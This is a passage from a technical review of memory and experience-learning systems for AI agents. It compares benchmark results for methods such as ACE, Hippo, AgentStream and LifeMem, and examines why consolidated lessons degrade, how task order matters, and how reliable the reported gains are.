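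The same caution applies to a broader comparison of seven memory systems, including ACE, Agent Workflow Memory and Dynamic Cheatsheet. It measures decline as the best score minus the final score, which can't be negative, so chance variation can count as decline even if true performance never changes. Some declines were still very large. On AppWorld, ACE lost 50 points from its peak with GPT-5.4-mini and 10 with Claude Sonnet 5, so small edits did not reliably protect its playbook. On WebShop, none of the systems lost more than 8 points with Claude Sonnet 5, and one lost nothing.

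Prompt length alone doesn't seem to explain the decline. Adding irrelevant puzzles to lengthen the prompt from about 99,000 to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than four points. This comparison doesn't show how much the first 99,000 tokens lower accuracy.

### Why the lessons go wrong

One cause is that the model combines episodes that don't belong together. In one run, GPT-5.4 went through 19 puzzles of all six types ten times, with correct solutions, and ended up with a single lesson, which was to find a large frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out the objects inside. This procedure is correct for some of the puzzles. On a new puzzle that required erasing every object of one colour, the agent followed the lesson, produced an empty grid and failed all ten test cases. Without memory, the same model passed all ten with a program of a few lines.

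GPT-5.4 can tell the types apart when it is allowed to keep whole episodes. In that version of the experiment, it eventually held examples of all six types, although this took 568 puzzles. When it had to consolidate after every eight puzzles, it often merged different types. To write a general lesson, the model must decide what several episodes have in common before it has seen enough of them to know.

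Lessons also lose the conditions under which they apply. In the ALFWorld experiment with 200 updates, one of the 42 lessons stored after 20 updates was that an agent can cool an object by using the fridge while holding it, without first putting it inside. After 200 updates, that lesson was gone. Of the 38 that remained, two were identical and 21 began with advice to always light the target object with the desk lamp. This helps with chores that involve examining something under a lamp, but only 8 of the 48 test tasks were of that kind, and the word "always" made the advice a distraction in the others.

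The effect builds up when an agent moves between tasks. In an experiment with 15 ScienceWorld tasks in sequence, one store combined lessons from every task so far, while another started afresh for each task. According to a language-model judge, the combined store accumulated overly general lessons about five times as fast, and useless ones about 20 times as fast. These labels depend on the judge's opinion, but the agent also scored lower with the combined store, which is consistent with them.

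A narrow series of tasks causes the opposite problem, overfitting, in which lessons match the details of past cases too closely. When the model repeatedly consolidated puzzles of a single type, the agent kept solving exact repeats but failed simple variations. A company could miss this decline if it tested an agent only on requests the agent had already handled.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also added failed attempts to the material, hoping they would help GPT-5.4 remove bad lessons. Instead, the model took a code fragment that recurred in the failed programs as evidence of a rule about shifting the strokes of letter-like shapes. No puzzle used such a rule. At the end of the run, two of the five stored lessons described it and gave detailed instructions for carrying it out.

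### Which part of an update does the damage

Streamed consolidation combines several operations that could each do harm. The model may lose information when it first turns an episode into a lesson. Existing lessons may bias the way it reads the next episode. Editing old entries may gradually degrade them. To separate these effects, Zhang, Lin and colleagues restricted what GPT-5.4 could see or change as it updated its memory after each of 400 puzzles.

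| What the model could do at each update | New puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---:|
| Nothing (no memory) | 38.6 |
| Add, edit and merge lessons | 43.2 |
| Add lessons while seeing the old ones | 50.0 |
| Add and delete lessons while seeing the old ones | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Keep the puzzles with their correct programs, and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Forbidding edits in place raised accuracy by 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons raised it by another 20. In this setting, the influence of earlier lessons on later ones therefore seems to have done more harm than editing in place, which the researchers describe as the most damaging single step. Each restricted version also appears to have been run only once, on 50 puzzles, and the version with edits varied by about 7 points across its ten runs, so the gain from forbidding edits could be noise.

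Hiding the old lessons did not help consistently. When the model read eight puzzles at a time, accuracy halfway through was slightly lower with the old lessons hidden. The model also couldn't tell when it was repeating a lesson, so it wrote almost five times as many entries and eventually ran out of room in the prompt. Deleting lessons was more practical. With batches of eight, the agent solved 66% of puzzles when the model could add and delete lessons, and 56% when it could only add them.

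Keeping the puzzles themselves worked best, partly because they came with working programs that the agent could copy. When the researchers supplied the solutions in ordinary language instead of as programs, accuracy was 70.4%, almost the same as with lessons the model wrote without seeing its old ones. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a model loses much when it first writes a lesson, but better evidence that the loss grows as later updates build on earlier ones.

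### Raw episodes as a baseline

If consolidation helps, an agent should do better with consolidated lessons than with the episodes that produced them. Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that every memory system should be tested this way. For comparison, they have the agent read stored episodes in its prompt, without lessons drawn from multiple episodes. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four repetitions for the two GPT models on ALFWorld.

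| Benchmark | Model | No memory | All episodes | ACE | Agent Workflow Memory | Dynamic Cheatsheet |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALFWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| ALFWorld | GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| ALFWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld | GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld | Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
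| AppWorld | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

Episodes had a large advantage on household chores. On AppWorld the differences were smaller, and distilled memory sometimes won by a few tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5, ACE solved 74 of 100 tasks, while the best of six ways of choosing episodes solved 70. With Qwen3.5-27B, ACE solved 76 when it could see correct solutions, compared with 73 for all the episodes.

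On WebShop, GPT-5-mini scored 59 out of 100 with Agent Workflow Memory and 53 with all the episodes, but 63 with a selection of 32 episodes. Zhang, Lin and colleagues count a distilled memory as beaten if any selection of episodes scores higher, which favors the episodes because there are several selections to compare. The ALFWorld results don't depend on this rule, since the full set of episodes beat all three systems by a wide margin.

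A model had first summarized each episode in this comparison to save space. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 turned each trajectory into a description of the situation, a cleaned-up list of actions and some strategic advice. The results therefore support keeping episodes separate more strongly than they support keeping them in raw form. They fit the earlier finding by Wang, Panaganti and Zhou that stored trajectories helped agents more than stored lessons did.

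### Keeping episodes and consolidating selectively

A simple remedy is to keep the episodes and let the agent decide when to write a lesson. In another experiment on ARC-AGI Stream, the model could keep an episode, delete one, or consolidate several into a lesson. It quickly filled the space for episodes, whether the limit was 50 or 100, and wrote few lessons. It generally solved more puzzles than a version that had to consolidate at every update and could not carry episodes over to the next.

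The benefit came from the episodes. When the agent could read only its lessons, it did no better than without memory. When it could read only the episodes, it kept nearly all the gain, and reading both added a few more points. A separate version that could keep and delete episodes but never write lessons did about as well as the version that could do all three.

Letting a model choose when to consolidate its lessons does not always help. In ten repeated runs, a model that could choose finished about 6 points ahead of one required to consolidate after every puzzle, but with batches of eight puzzles, it finished 8 points behind. Waiting for more evidence helped whether consolidation was optional or compulsory. When it was compulsory, accuracy rose from 43.2% with single puzzles to 59.0% with batches of 32, still well below the 76.6% that the agent reached with the original solutions.

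The agent can also read its lessons more sceptically. Zhang, Lin and colleagues used GEPA, a method that improves a prompt through repeated trials, on a store that ten rounds of updates had damaged. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The winning prompt told the agent to treat each stored strategy as a tentative hint and to ignore any that conflicted with the examples. Some of the harm had therefore come from trusting bad lessons too much, though the instruction couldn't restore what the good lessons had contained before the damage.

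Zhang, Lin and colleagues argue that agents will eventually need general lessons, because a record of raw episodes grows without limit and separate cases don't easily show how to combine parts of them in a new situation. They say agents should write these lessons selectively and keep the evidence. WikiTrace follows a similar principle by linking each insight to its original trajectory.

### Replacing lessons without rewriting the store

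A store can also become less useful when nobody rewrites it. In *Hippo*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.6 Sol through a long series of software repairs and tested it at intervals on the first 50 tasks and on 50 tasks it had never seen. With either Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank, performance improved at first, then fell below the level without memory on both sets, while the store kept growing throughout.

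Song and colleagues suggest two explanations. New entries may crowd out useful old ones when the agent searches its store, and bad lessons may mislead the agent each time it retrieves them. They did not test these explanations separately. If either is correct, an agent needs some way to remove entries in addition to avoiding rewriting.

Their own system, Hippo, makes limited changes to its store:

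1. The agent attempts a task eight times, using the same stored lessons each time.
2. A judge model reviews each attempt. If an attempt failed, or succeeded through faulty reasoning, a model writes a reflection on it.
3. A model compares the attempts and writes a candidate lesson, including the conditions under which it applies. It skips this step if all eight attempts succeeded for sound reasons.
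4. The system retrieves similar lessons from the store, and a model compares them with the candidate. It discards the candidate if it is a duplicate. Otherwise it adds a new entry and deletes any that the new one replaces.

Deleting one lesson and adding another can change the advice, but all other entries keep their exact wording, so these edits can't gradually alter the rest of the store.

After 400 tasks, the agent with Hippo solved 86% of the early tasks and 82% of the unseen ones. The better of the two rival systems scored 24 points lower on the early tasks and 22 points lower on the unseen ones. Hippo stored 83 entries, compared with 270 for Agent Workflow Memory and 665 for ReasoningBank. A version of Hippo that never deleted anything scored 14 and 16 points lower than the full version, so removing entries seems to have contributed much of the advantage. These results come from a single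 sequence of tasks and two sets of 50 test tasks, and other sequences might give different results.

An experiment on WebArena compared ways of updating the store while keeping the comparison of eight attempts the same:

| How Hippo updated its store | WebArena tasks solved (%) |
|---|---:|
| No memory | 64.2 |
| Add entries only | 70.1 |
| Add, edit and merge entries repeatedly | 54.6 |
| Add and delete entries | 72.9 |

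After repeated rewriting, the agent scored almost 10 points lower than it did with no memory. This result, from a different model and more realistic tasks, supports the puzzle experiments by Zhang, Lin and colleagues. In both studies, the agent did worst when the model could edit old entries, better when it could only add new ones, and better still when it could add and delete.

Comparing several attempts also helped. When a model summarized each attempt separately and added the results to the store, the agent solved only 61.3% of tasks. Hippo's advantage therefore comes partly from writing better lessons, which takes eight attempts per task.

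Those attempts help even without memory. On average across four of the websites, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 64.3% of single attempts and solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight attempts. Hippo's 72.9% is more useful than the 73.6% because it is an average over individual attempts, while using one success in eight requires some way to recognize the successful attempt.

Some of the gain came from closely related tasks. In one example, the agent had to create a private project on a code-hosting site and invite two people. It succeeded once in eight attempts, and Hippo stored a lesson about where to send invitations and how to confirm them. On four similar tasks, the agent went from no successes to eight out of eight. The lesson was useful, but it only had to carry over to requests of almost the same form.

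### Training lessons into the model's weights

Two papers from October 2026 describe methods that train lessons into a model instead of adding them to a growing text store. In *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026) describe Self-Direction, which gives each lesson its own adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies how a model behaves. The original weights stay frozen, but the agent no longer runs on a completely fixed model.

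The agent first attempts each task without an adapter. If it fails, it reflects on the trajectory and writes up to 24 short examples of better behaviour. Training an adapter on these examples takes about a minute and a half on a powerful graphics processor, and the adapter takes up about 85 megabytes. The agent then tries again with the adapter. If that attempt also fails, it makes a final one without the adapter. The system can load an existing adapter for a later task that resembles the original one.

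Kansal and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3.6-27B on three benchmarks, including GAIA and Claw-Eval. GAIA consists of research questions that require web searches and other tools, and Claw-Eval covers office work with simulated email, calendars and business software.

| Benchmark | First attempt, no adapter (%) | Self-Direction (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| GAIA | 38.8 | 55.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 51.7 | 65.5 |
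| Claw-Eval | 64.4 | 73.3 |

Part of these gains comes from trying again. On GAIA, giving the original model three attempts raised the share of tasks solved by 10.9 points, so only about 6 of Self-Direction's 17 points exceed what retrying alone achieved. But Self-Direction used fewer attempts, averaging 2.1 per task, while the original model needed six to solve as many tasks.

On the same benchmark, putting the reflections in the prompt scored 10.3 points lower than putting them in the weights, and slightly lower than plain retrying. A single text file of lessons collected from many tasks also did worse than the adapters. The complete record of failed trajectories and reflections would have been more than ten times the length of the model's context window.

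The adapters also made corrections last longer. Kansal and colleagues gave the agent 185 tasks it had previously failed, three times each, with two attempts each time. With Self-Direction, the agent succeeded all three times on 18.9% of the tasks, compared with 9.7% for plain retrying. A correction that worked the first time kept working through the third in 67% of cases, up from 43%. The agent still failed at least one of the three times on about four in five tasks.

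Combining lessons and choosing among them remain problems after the lessons are moved into weights. One adapter trained on all the reflections performed worse than separate adapters, which resembles the damage from merging written lessons. Loading the wrong adapter made the agent worse than the original model. An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for, and people can't read it to find a mistake. Like Reflexion, the method needs a reliable sign that an attempt has failed.

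In *Internalizing Agent Experience into Diffusion Model Weights via On-Policy Context Distillation*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained lessons into an image generator instead of a language model. In their system, an agent turns a user's request into a detailed prompt, checks the generated image and revises the prompt if necessary. It also stores written skills for later requests. The researchers then trained the generator to produce, from the user's original request alone, the image it would have produced with the agent's improved prompt.

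The generator kept only part of the benefit. Its average score on four benchmarks rose from 60.5 to 65.1 without the agent's help, but the original generator reached 81.8 with the agent and its skills. When the researchers trained it with prompts from unrelated tasks, the score rose only to 61.1, so the gain depended mainly on the content of the prompts.

However, training replaced much of what the written skills had contributed. Wang, Liu and colleagues cleared the skills, combined the agent with the updated generator and got a score of 82.3, slightly higher than before. They then let the agent learn a new set of skills, which raised the average to 84.2 but lowered the score on one benchmark from 73.7 to 69.5. The system kept improving over two rounds, but the new skills added 1.8 points on average, compared with 2.6 for the original set.

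## How much agents gain over a stream of tasks

Researchers usually plot an agent's progress over a stream as a running average, the share of all tasks so far that the agent has solved. This curve can keep rising long after the agent has stopped learning. Suppose an agent solves 50% of its first 40 tasks and 60% of all later ones:

| Tasks completed | Success on the latest tasks (%) | Running average (%) |
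|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 60 | 55 |
| 200 | 60 | 58 |
| 400 | 60 | 59 |

Learning stopped at task 40, but the average is still rising at task 400 because the weak early results make up a shrinking share of the total. A gap between two running averages can widen for the same reason, as in MemGuard's curves. Running averages also hide decline, so if an agent solves 60% of its first 300 tasks and 50% of the next 100, its average falls only to 57.5%.

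If a paper gives the running average at two points, readers can work out what happened between them. Let A(m) and A(n) be the averages after m and n tasks. The success rate on the tasks in between is

[n·A(n) − m·A(m)] / (n − m)

For tasks 81 to 200 in the example, this gives (200 × 58 − 80 × 55)/120 = 60%.

Compounding would appear as a gap between agents with and without memory that grows from one block of tasks to the next. Chance makes this growth hard to detect. About 19% of tasks changed outcome between IBM's identical AppWorld runs. At that rate, a gap measured once over 100 tasks has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 4.4 points. Distinguishing a two-point gap from a later five-point gap would take about 1,700 tasks per block, or many repetitions of a shorter stream.

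### Five methods on 300 tasks

Yan and colleagues built AgentStream to test whether gains reported on single benchmarks persist in more varied streams of tasks. They tested five methods, including ACE and ReasoningBank, with GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7. Of the other three methods, A-Mem stores linked notes and revises them as new ones arrive, AutoSkill extracts reusable skills and refines them over time, and the one they call Harness revises the agent's instructions, skills and memories together.

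The stream contains 50 tasks from each of six benchmarks: AppWorld, SWE-bench Verified, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), BFCL, BrowseComp-Plus and Tau2. BFCL tests whether an agent calls the right software functions over several turns. BrowseComp-Plus consists of research questions that require searching a fixed collection of documents. In Tau2, the agent provides a telecom company's technical support to a simulated customer, who can also take actions.

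Yan and colleagues did not give the agents the correct answers. They ran every combination of method and model in three arrangements, each with three random task orders, so each arrangement has 45 comparisons with the no-memory agent.

| Arrangement | Average gain (points) | Equivalent in tasks out of 300 | Comparisons above no memory |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A separate store for each benchmark | 1.37 | 4.1 | 34 of 45 |
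| One store, benchmarks in sequence | 0.75 | 2.3 | 28 of 45 |
| One store, all tasks mixed | 0.90 | 2.7 | 28 of 45 |

On average, then, memory was worth between two and four extra tasks out of 300. The result depended on the model:

| Model | Score without memory (%) | Gain, separate stores | Gain, in sequence | Gain, mixed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | 45.8 | −0.35 | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.6 | +2.71 | +1.98 | +2.41 |
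| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.9 | +1.75 | +1.05 | +0.90 |

Individual combinations of model and method varied more. Gemini with ACE gained 5.4 points, or about 16 tasks, in the sequence, while GPT-5.4 with ACE lost 3.4 points, or about 10 tasks, in the mixed stream.

Some companies may care more about the effect on cost. In a single evaluation, ReasoningBank cut Gemini's cost per task from $4.04 to about $2.60 and raised its score by 2.3 points. A-Mem was the only method that raised GPT-5.4's average score there, but it made each task almost six times as expensive.

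### How much of the gain could be chance

The scores without memory are identical for all three random orders and have no reported spread, which suggests that Yan and colleagues ran each model without memory once and reused the result. If so, the 45 comparisons in each arrangement depend on only three baseline runs. If one of those runs scored low by chance, all five methods would look better than they are with that model, and averaging over more methods wouldn't correct the error.

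If results vary between runs as much as they did in IBM's tests, a single baseline score over 300 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Averaging over three models reduces this to about one point, which is still large compared with a gain of 1.37 points.

AgentStream also accidentally repeats one experiment. Its sequence begins with AppWorld and an empty store, with the tasks in the same order as in the separate AppWorld runs, so the two setups are the same for those tasks. Yet Gemini's AppWorld scores differed between them by three points on average and by as much as seven.

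Scores varied much more on Tau2, where GPT-5.4 with A-Mem and a separate store solved 12%, 54% and 84% of the same 50 tasks in the three random orders. The 72-point gap between the best and worst orders is enough to move the average over all six benchmarks by 12 points.

The next table gives each model's gain on each benchmark, averaged over the five methods and three arrangements.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.7 |
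|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AppWorld | −5.9 | +0.4 | +3.9 |
| BFCL | +0.1 | +2.6 | −1.8 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | −2.3 | +10.4 | +0.3 |
| HLE | +6.0 | −1.2 | −2.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified | −1.7 | +0.3 | +1.2 |
| Tau2 | +0.6 | +1.4 | +6.7 |

Nearly three quarters of Gemini's overall gain comes from BrowseComp-Plus, where it answered 17 of 50 questions without memory. About nine tenths of Claude's comes from Tau2. On each benchmark, at most one model gained more than four points. Either unlucky baseline runs or real differences in what each model can learn would produce this pattern. Gemini beat its BrowseComp-Plus baseline with every method in every arrangement, so part of that gain may be real. Repeating the baseline a few times would help distinguish the two explanations.

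### Results by position in the stream

Yan and colleagues show results over the stream only as curves of running averages, but their final scores also give some information about the effect of a task's position. An agent that reaches Tau2 in the sequence has already stored experience from 250 other tasks, while an agent with separate stores starts Tau2 with none. If a growing store helped in general, the first agent should do better relative to the second as the sequence goes on. This comparison doesn't use the no-memory baseline, so an unlucky baseline run can't distort it.

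| Benchmark, in order | Tasks already completed in the sequence | Score in sequence minus score with separate stores (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AppWorld | 0 | −0.5 |
| BFCL | 50 | −0.9 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | −2.0 |
| HLE | 150 | +1.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 200 | −0.5 |
| Tau2 | 250 | −1.2 |

These averages over all methods and models show no upward trend. The difference on AppWorld must be due to chance, since neither agent had any earlier experience, and most of the other differences are not much larger.

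Experience from one benchmark may be of little use on the next, so these results don't rule out compounding among similar tasks. Compounding has little chance to appear in AgentStream, because even the longest stream includes only 50 tasks of each kind.

### Whether weaker models gain more or less

Yan and colleagues conclude that a model needs a certain level of capability before it can benefit from its own experience. In their explanation, GPT-5.4 fails too often to produce good lessons, Gemini solves enough tasks to learn from and still has room to improve, and Claude already does well, so it has less to gain.

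The results on individual benchmarks don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.4 lost the most on AppWorld, where its score without memory was the highest of the three models. It gained the most on HLE, where it had solved one of 50 questions. Gemini scored 52% on HLE, so GPT-5.4's 2% may reflect a problem with the setup more than a lack of ability. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that another agent framework could change the models' ranking.

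Gemini's lead over Claude also depends on BrowseComp-Plus. Over the other five benchmarks, Gemini gained an average of 0.7 points and Claude 1.4.

In *LifeMem*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026) found that weaker models gained more. Their system groups trajectories that follow a similar workflow, even if they're from different environments, and writes one skill for each group. On a new task, the agent reads the most similar trajectories from the same environment and the skills written for their groups. The scores below are averages over test tasks that include household chores, web searches and customer service.

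| Model | No memory | With LifeMem | Gain (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o-mini | 28.8 | 44.1 | 15.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 34.0 | 46.5 | 12.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 41.1 | 48.0 | 6.9 |

The two findings are compatible because the agents learned from different sources. In AgentStream, a model that solves few tasks has few successes to learn from. In the LifeMem experiments, the agents started with a store that Qiu and colleagues had built from more than 12,000 training examples. GPT-4.1 had written the skills and produced some of the trajectories, so a weak model could benefit before solving any tasks itself. With the trajectories alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 42.8, so they accounted for most of its gain.

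Memory also lowered the web browsing score of DeepSeek, the strongest of the three models. The score fell from 48.1 to 34.1 with LifeMem, and by about as much with the three rival memory systems. DeepSeek's overall gain came from other tasks, such as data analysis, where its score rose from 37.5 to 68.8.

### How the order of tasks matters

In AgentStream, the differences between arrangements are small when averaged over all the methods. The mixed stream beat the sequence in 10 of the 15 combinations of method and model, but a fair coin gives at least 10 heads in 15 tosses about 15% of the time. The methods themselves differ more:

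| Method | What the agent reads | Gain, separate stores | Gain, in sequence | Gain, mixed |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ACE | The whole playbook | +2.28 | +2.26 | −1.26 |
| Harness | Instructions revised with experience | +1.91 | −0.86 | +1.01 |
| A-Mem | Retrieved notes | +1.93 | +1.71 | +2.22 |
| ReasoningBank | Retrieved notes | +0.78 | +0.46 | +1.79 |
| AutoSkill | Retrieved skills | −0.07 | +0.19 | +0.72 |

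ACE scored 3.5 points lower on the mixed stream than with separate playbooks, a difference of about 11 tasks. Yan and colleagues attribute this to interference. An agent repairing software also has to read advice about phone bills and search engines, which a retrieval system can leave out. Models with larger playbooks lost more points, which fits this account. By the end of the mixed stream, the playbook had 1,251 entries with Claude, 552 with GPT-5.4 and 209 with Gemini, and their scores were 5.1, 4.7 and 0.8 points lower, respectively.

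But when the six benchmarks come in sequence, the playbook also collects advice from all of them, and ACE kept its full average gain. Interference can explain both results only if mixing the tasks also made the entries worse, for example by making it harder for the model to tell which kind of task each lesson applied to.

Qiu and colleagues tested the effect of order more clearly. They kept the trajectories the same and tested the agent only after the system had processed all of them, so the order could affect only how the system sorted and summarized its experience.

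| Order of the trajectories | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---:|---:|
| No memory | 28.8 | 41.1 |
| Similar tasks together | 44.1 | 48.0 |
| Random order | 39.6 | 44.3 |
| Random order, processed in batches of five | 41.6 | 46.7 |

With a random order, GPT-4o-mini kept about 70% of its gain and DeepSeek a little under half. LifeMem has to place each trajectory in a group as it arrives. When similar trajectories are far apart in the stream, the system has less to compare each one with and may group them badly. It can later divide a group of more than 50 trajectories if they have become too varied, which it measures as

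R = |x(1) + … + x(n)| / n

where each x is a trajectory's embedding scaled to length 1. R is 1 when all the embeddings point in the same direction, and the system divides the group when R falls below 0.95. The results suggest that such later corrections don't fully make up for a poor order. Waiting for five trajectories before updating the store recovered 45% of GPT-4o-mini's loss and 65% of DeepSeek's.

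Qiu and colleagues also measured whether later experience harms performance on earlier kinds of task. They tested an agent on each benchmark just after it had learned that benchmark, and again after it had learned all the others. With LifeMem, the second score was on average 3% to 7% higher than the first, depending on the model. With AutoSkill, it was 6% to 9% lower. A store can therefore become less useful for old tasks while it grows, as in the experiments on repeated rewriting.

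A company can't choose the order of its customers' requests, but it can keep a separate store for each kind of work, or wait to add new trajectories until it has several to compare.

### Streams that supply the right answer

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Disuse*, report much larger gains for Hippocam, a memory system that continually condenses an agent's history. It keeps a list of the agent's current purposes, from general to specific. Once the agent has achieved or abandoned a purpose, a model replaces the record of that work with a short account of the outcome and any lesson. As the history grows, a model condenses the older accounts again, so details that the agent doesn't use gradually disappear from its prompt. The system keeps the original messages, which the agent can open if it needs a missing detail.

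Zeng and colleagues tested Hippocam and six other memory systems with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on StreamBench, a benchmark designed for streams of tasks. The agent diagnoses patients from descriptions in the DDXPlus stream and chooses which of 50 programming interfaces to use for a request in the ToolBench stream. After each task, it learns whether it was right and sees the reference answer.

Over the first 150 tasks of each stream, Hippocam raised average accuracy from 69.0% to 81.7%, an average of 19 more correct tasks per stream. Zeng and colleagues then ran the leading systems on to task 300. They report running averages at tasks 150 and 300, which together give the accuracy on the second 150 tasks.

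| Stream | System | Tasks 1–150 (%) | Tasks 151–300 (%) |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| DDXPlus | No memory | 74.7 | Not reported |
| DDXPlus | A-Mem | 84.0 | 98.7 |
| DDXPlus | Letta | 86.0 | 97.3 |
| DDXPlus | Hippocam | 87.3 | 98.7 |
| ToolBench | No memory | 63.3 | Not reported |
| ToolBench | HiAgent | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| ToolBench | mem0 | 68.7 | 69.3 |
| ToolBench | A-Mem | 74.0 | 74.7 |
| ToolBench | Letta | 76.7 | 78.0 |
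| ToolBench | Hippocam | 76.0 | 81.3 |

On DDXPlus, Hippocam's running average rises from 87.3% to 93.0%, which understates the improvement because the average includes earlier tasks. The agent got two of the last 150 diagnoses wrong. If the no-memory agent had stayed at 74.7%, Hippocam's lead over it would have grown from about 13 points to 24. But there are no results for the no-memory agent after task 150, so we can't tell whether the later cases were easier. All three memory systems improved by 11 to 15 points, which could reflect either learning or easier cases.

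HiAgent can roughly stand in for the missing baseline on ToolBench. It did slightly worse than no memory on the first half of the tasks, and its accuracy was exactly the same on both halves, so the later tasks were probably no easier. Hippocam rose from 114 correct answers in the first half to 122 in the second. Its lead over HiAgent grew, as it would if gains compounded, but eight tasks in a single run could easily be chance. Letta got two more tasks right in the second half and A-Mem one more, so their gains had nearly levelled off.

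Even a reliable increase on StreamBench could come from the agent's stored examples covering more of the tasks rather than from compounding, because each reference answer gives the agent a correct example and the same diagnoses and interfaces keep coming up.

When Zeng and colleagues made Hippocam discard old messages as the prompt filled up, instead of condensing them, its accuracy over the 300 ToolBench tasks fell from 78.7% to 65.7%, close to the no-memory score on the first half. This result is consistent with the evidence that repeated rewriting damages lessons, because the test compared condensing old experience with forgetting it entirely, and the full system kept the original messages beneath each summary.

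Zeng and colleagues ran each system once, with unequal amounts of computation. On StreamBench, Hippocam also had its usual tools, while the other systems could only submit answers. Hippocam's lead over Letta, 81.7% to 81.3%, is too small to mean much in these conditions.

### A small store provides most of the benefit

Another way to look for compounding is to vary how much experience an agent has before a test. If gains compound, each additional batch should improve performance more than the one before.

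By contrast, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Mem2Evolve* that a relatively small store produced most of their agent's improvement, and that enlarging it further brought diminishing returns. The agent, which uses GPT-5-chat, writes lessons after each task and also creates new software tools and instructions for specialized assistants. It doesn't receive correct answers. Instead, a model judges each attempt, and the system tests each new tool before storing it. Cheng and colleagues filled the store using part of each benchmark and tested the agent on the rest.

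They suggest that the first tasks already supply most of the widely useful tools and lessons. This matches the plateau after about 40 map tasks with Agent Workflow Memory. The test design may also explain part of the levelling off, because the agent that began with an empty store could build one as it worked, so a head start was worth less as the test went on.

Mem2Evolve gained more from creating tools than from storing lessons. Starting with only a web search tool and no stored experience, the agent averaged 70.2% over eight benchmarks, compared with 51.7% for the best simple way of prompting the same model. Preventing it from creating tools lowered the average by 10.3 points. Removing the stored lessons about building tools lowered it by 3.1 points, and removing those about carrying out tasks lowered it by 4.7. A new tool, such as a program that reads a new type of file, lets the agent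 do something it couldn't do before, which a note about strategy rarely does.

### Why the reported gains differ so much

Three methods appear in both AgentStream and the StreamBench tests, so their gains can be compared across the two settings.

| Method | Gain in AgentStream, separate stores (points) | Gain on StreamBench, first 150 tasks (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| A-Mem | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| ACE | +2.3 | +6.0 |
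| ReasoningBank | +0.8 | −0.7 |

Feedback probably explains much of the difference for A-Mem and ACE. On StreamBench, they could store the right answer after every mistake, while in AgentStream they had to judge whether they had made one. The StreamBench tasks are also shorter and more alike, and the stream is three times as long as each AgentStream benchmark. Since the models differ too, the comparison can't separate these causes. ReasoningBank gained nothing even with the answers available, perhaps because its general strategies leave out the details that identify a particular diagnosis or interface.

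Similarity between tasks may also explain why ACE did so much better in its own researchers' tests. On AppWorld's harder tasks, Zhang, Hu and colleagues reported an increase from 41.5% to 66.0% when ACE learned during the test without correct solutions, or to 61.4% when it started with an empty playbook. Yan and colleagues also withheld the solutions, but they used only 50 tasks from the same set. With separate stores, Claude gained 6.3 points and Gemini 1.4, while GPT-5.4 lost 5.5. An agent that works through the full set can reuse a lesson on other versions of the same request. A sample of 50 probably leaves out most of those versions and gives the playbook less time to grow.

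Who ran the tests may also matter. The Hippocam, LifeMem and Mem2Evolve papers each test their own system, which its developers had every reason to tune carefully. Yan and colleagues mostly compared other people's methods, so they were less likely to favour one, but they had to adapt each method to a new framework and may not have found its best settings.

Newer models don't necessarily turn experience into lasting gains. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did well on StreamBench with several memory systems, but it had the correct answers to learn from. GPT-5.6 Sol is newer than every model in AgentStream, yet in Song and colleagues' tests it eventually did worse with Agent Workflow Memory or ReasoningBank than without memory.

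## How far lessons carry to other tasks, models and tools

Many benchmark tasks are near-repeats of one another, so a lesson can raise an agent's score without being useful for anything else. To measure how general a lesson is, researchers test it on tasks increasingly different from the one that produced it.

### Other requests, websites and subject areas

WebArena's designers created tasks by writing templates and filling in each one several times. A template might ask for the zip code of a place, with a different place in each task. To remove these near-repeats, Wang, Mao and colleagues picked one task at random from each template and ran Agent Workflow Memory on the resulting 197 tasks.

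On the smaller set, which had only one version of each request, the GPT-4 agent solved 33.2% of tasks with workflows and 20.5% without, a gain of 12.7 points, or about 25 tasks. The gain on the full benchmark was 16.5 to 20.5 points, depending on the baseline. Most of the benefit remained when the agent could no longer reuse a workflow on another version of the same request. The agent also had only a quarter as many tasks to learn from, which may explain part of the drop in the gain. With workflows, it solved about seven more of the 24 tasks on the forum but only two more of the 45 on the code-hosting site.

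Each website had its own store, so this experiment doesn't show whether workflows carry over between websites. Mind2Web allows such a test because some of its test tasks use websites or whole subject areas missing from the training examples. The table gives the percentage of correct steps with GPT-4.

| Test tasks | MindAct, no workflows | Workflows from training tasks | Workflows learned during the test |
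|---|---:|---:|---:|
| New tasks on familiar websites | 36.2 | 45.1 | 43.6 |
| New websites in familiar subject areas | 30.1 | 33.7 | 33.9 |
| New subject areas | 18.6 | 32.6 | 35.5 |

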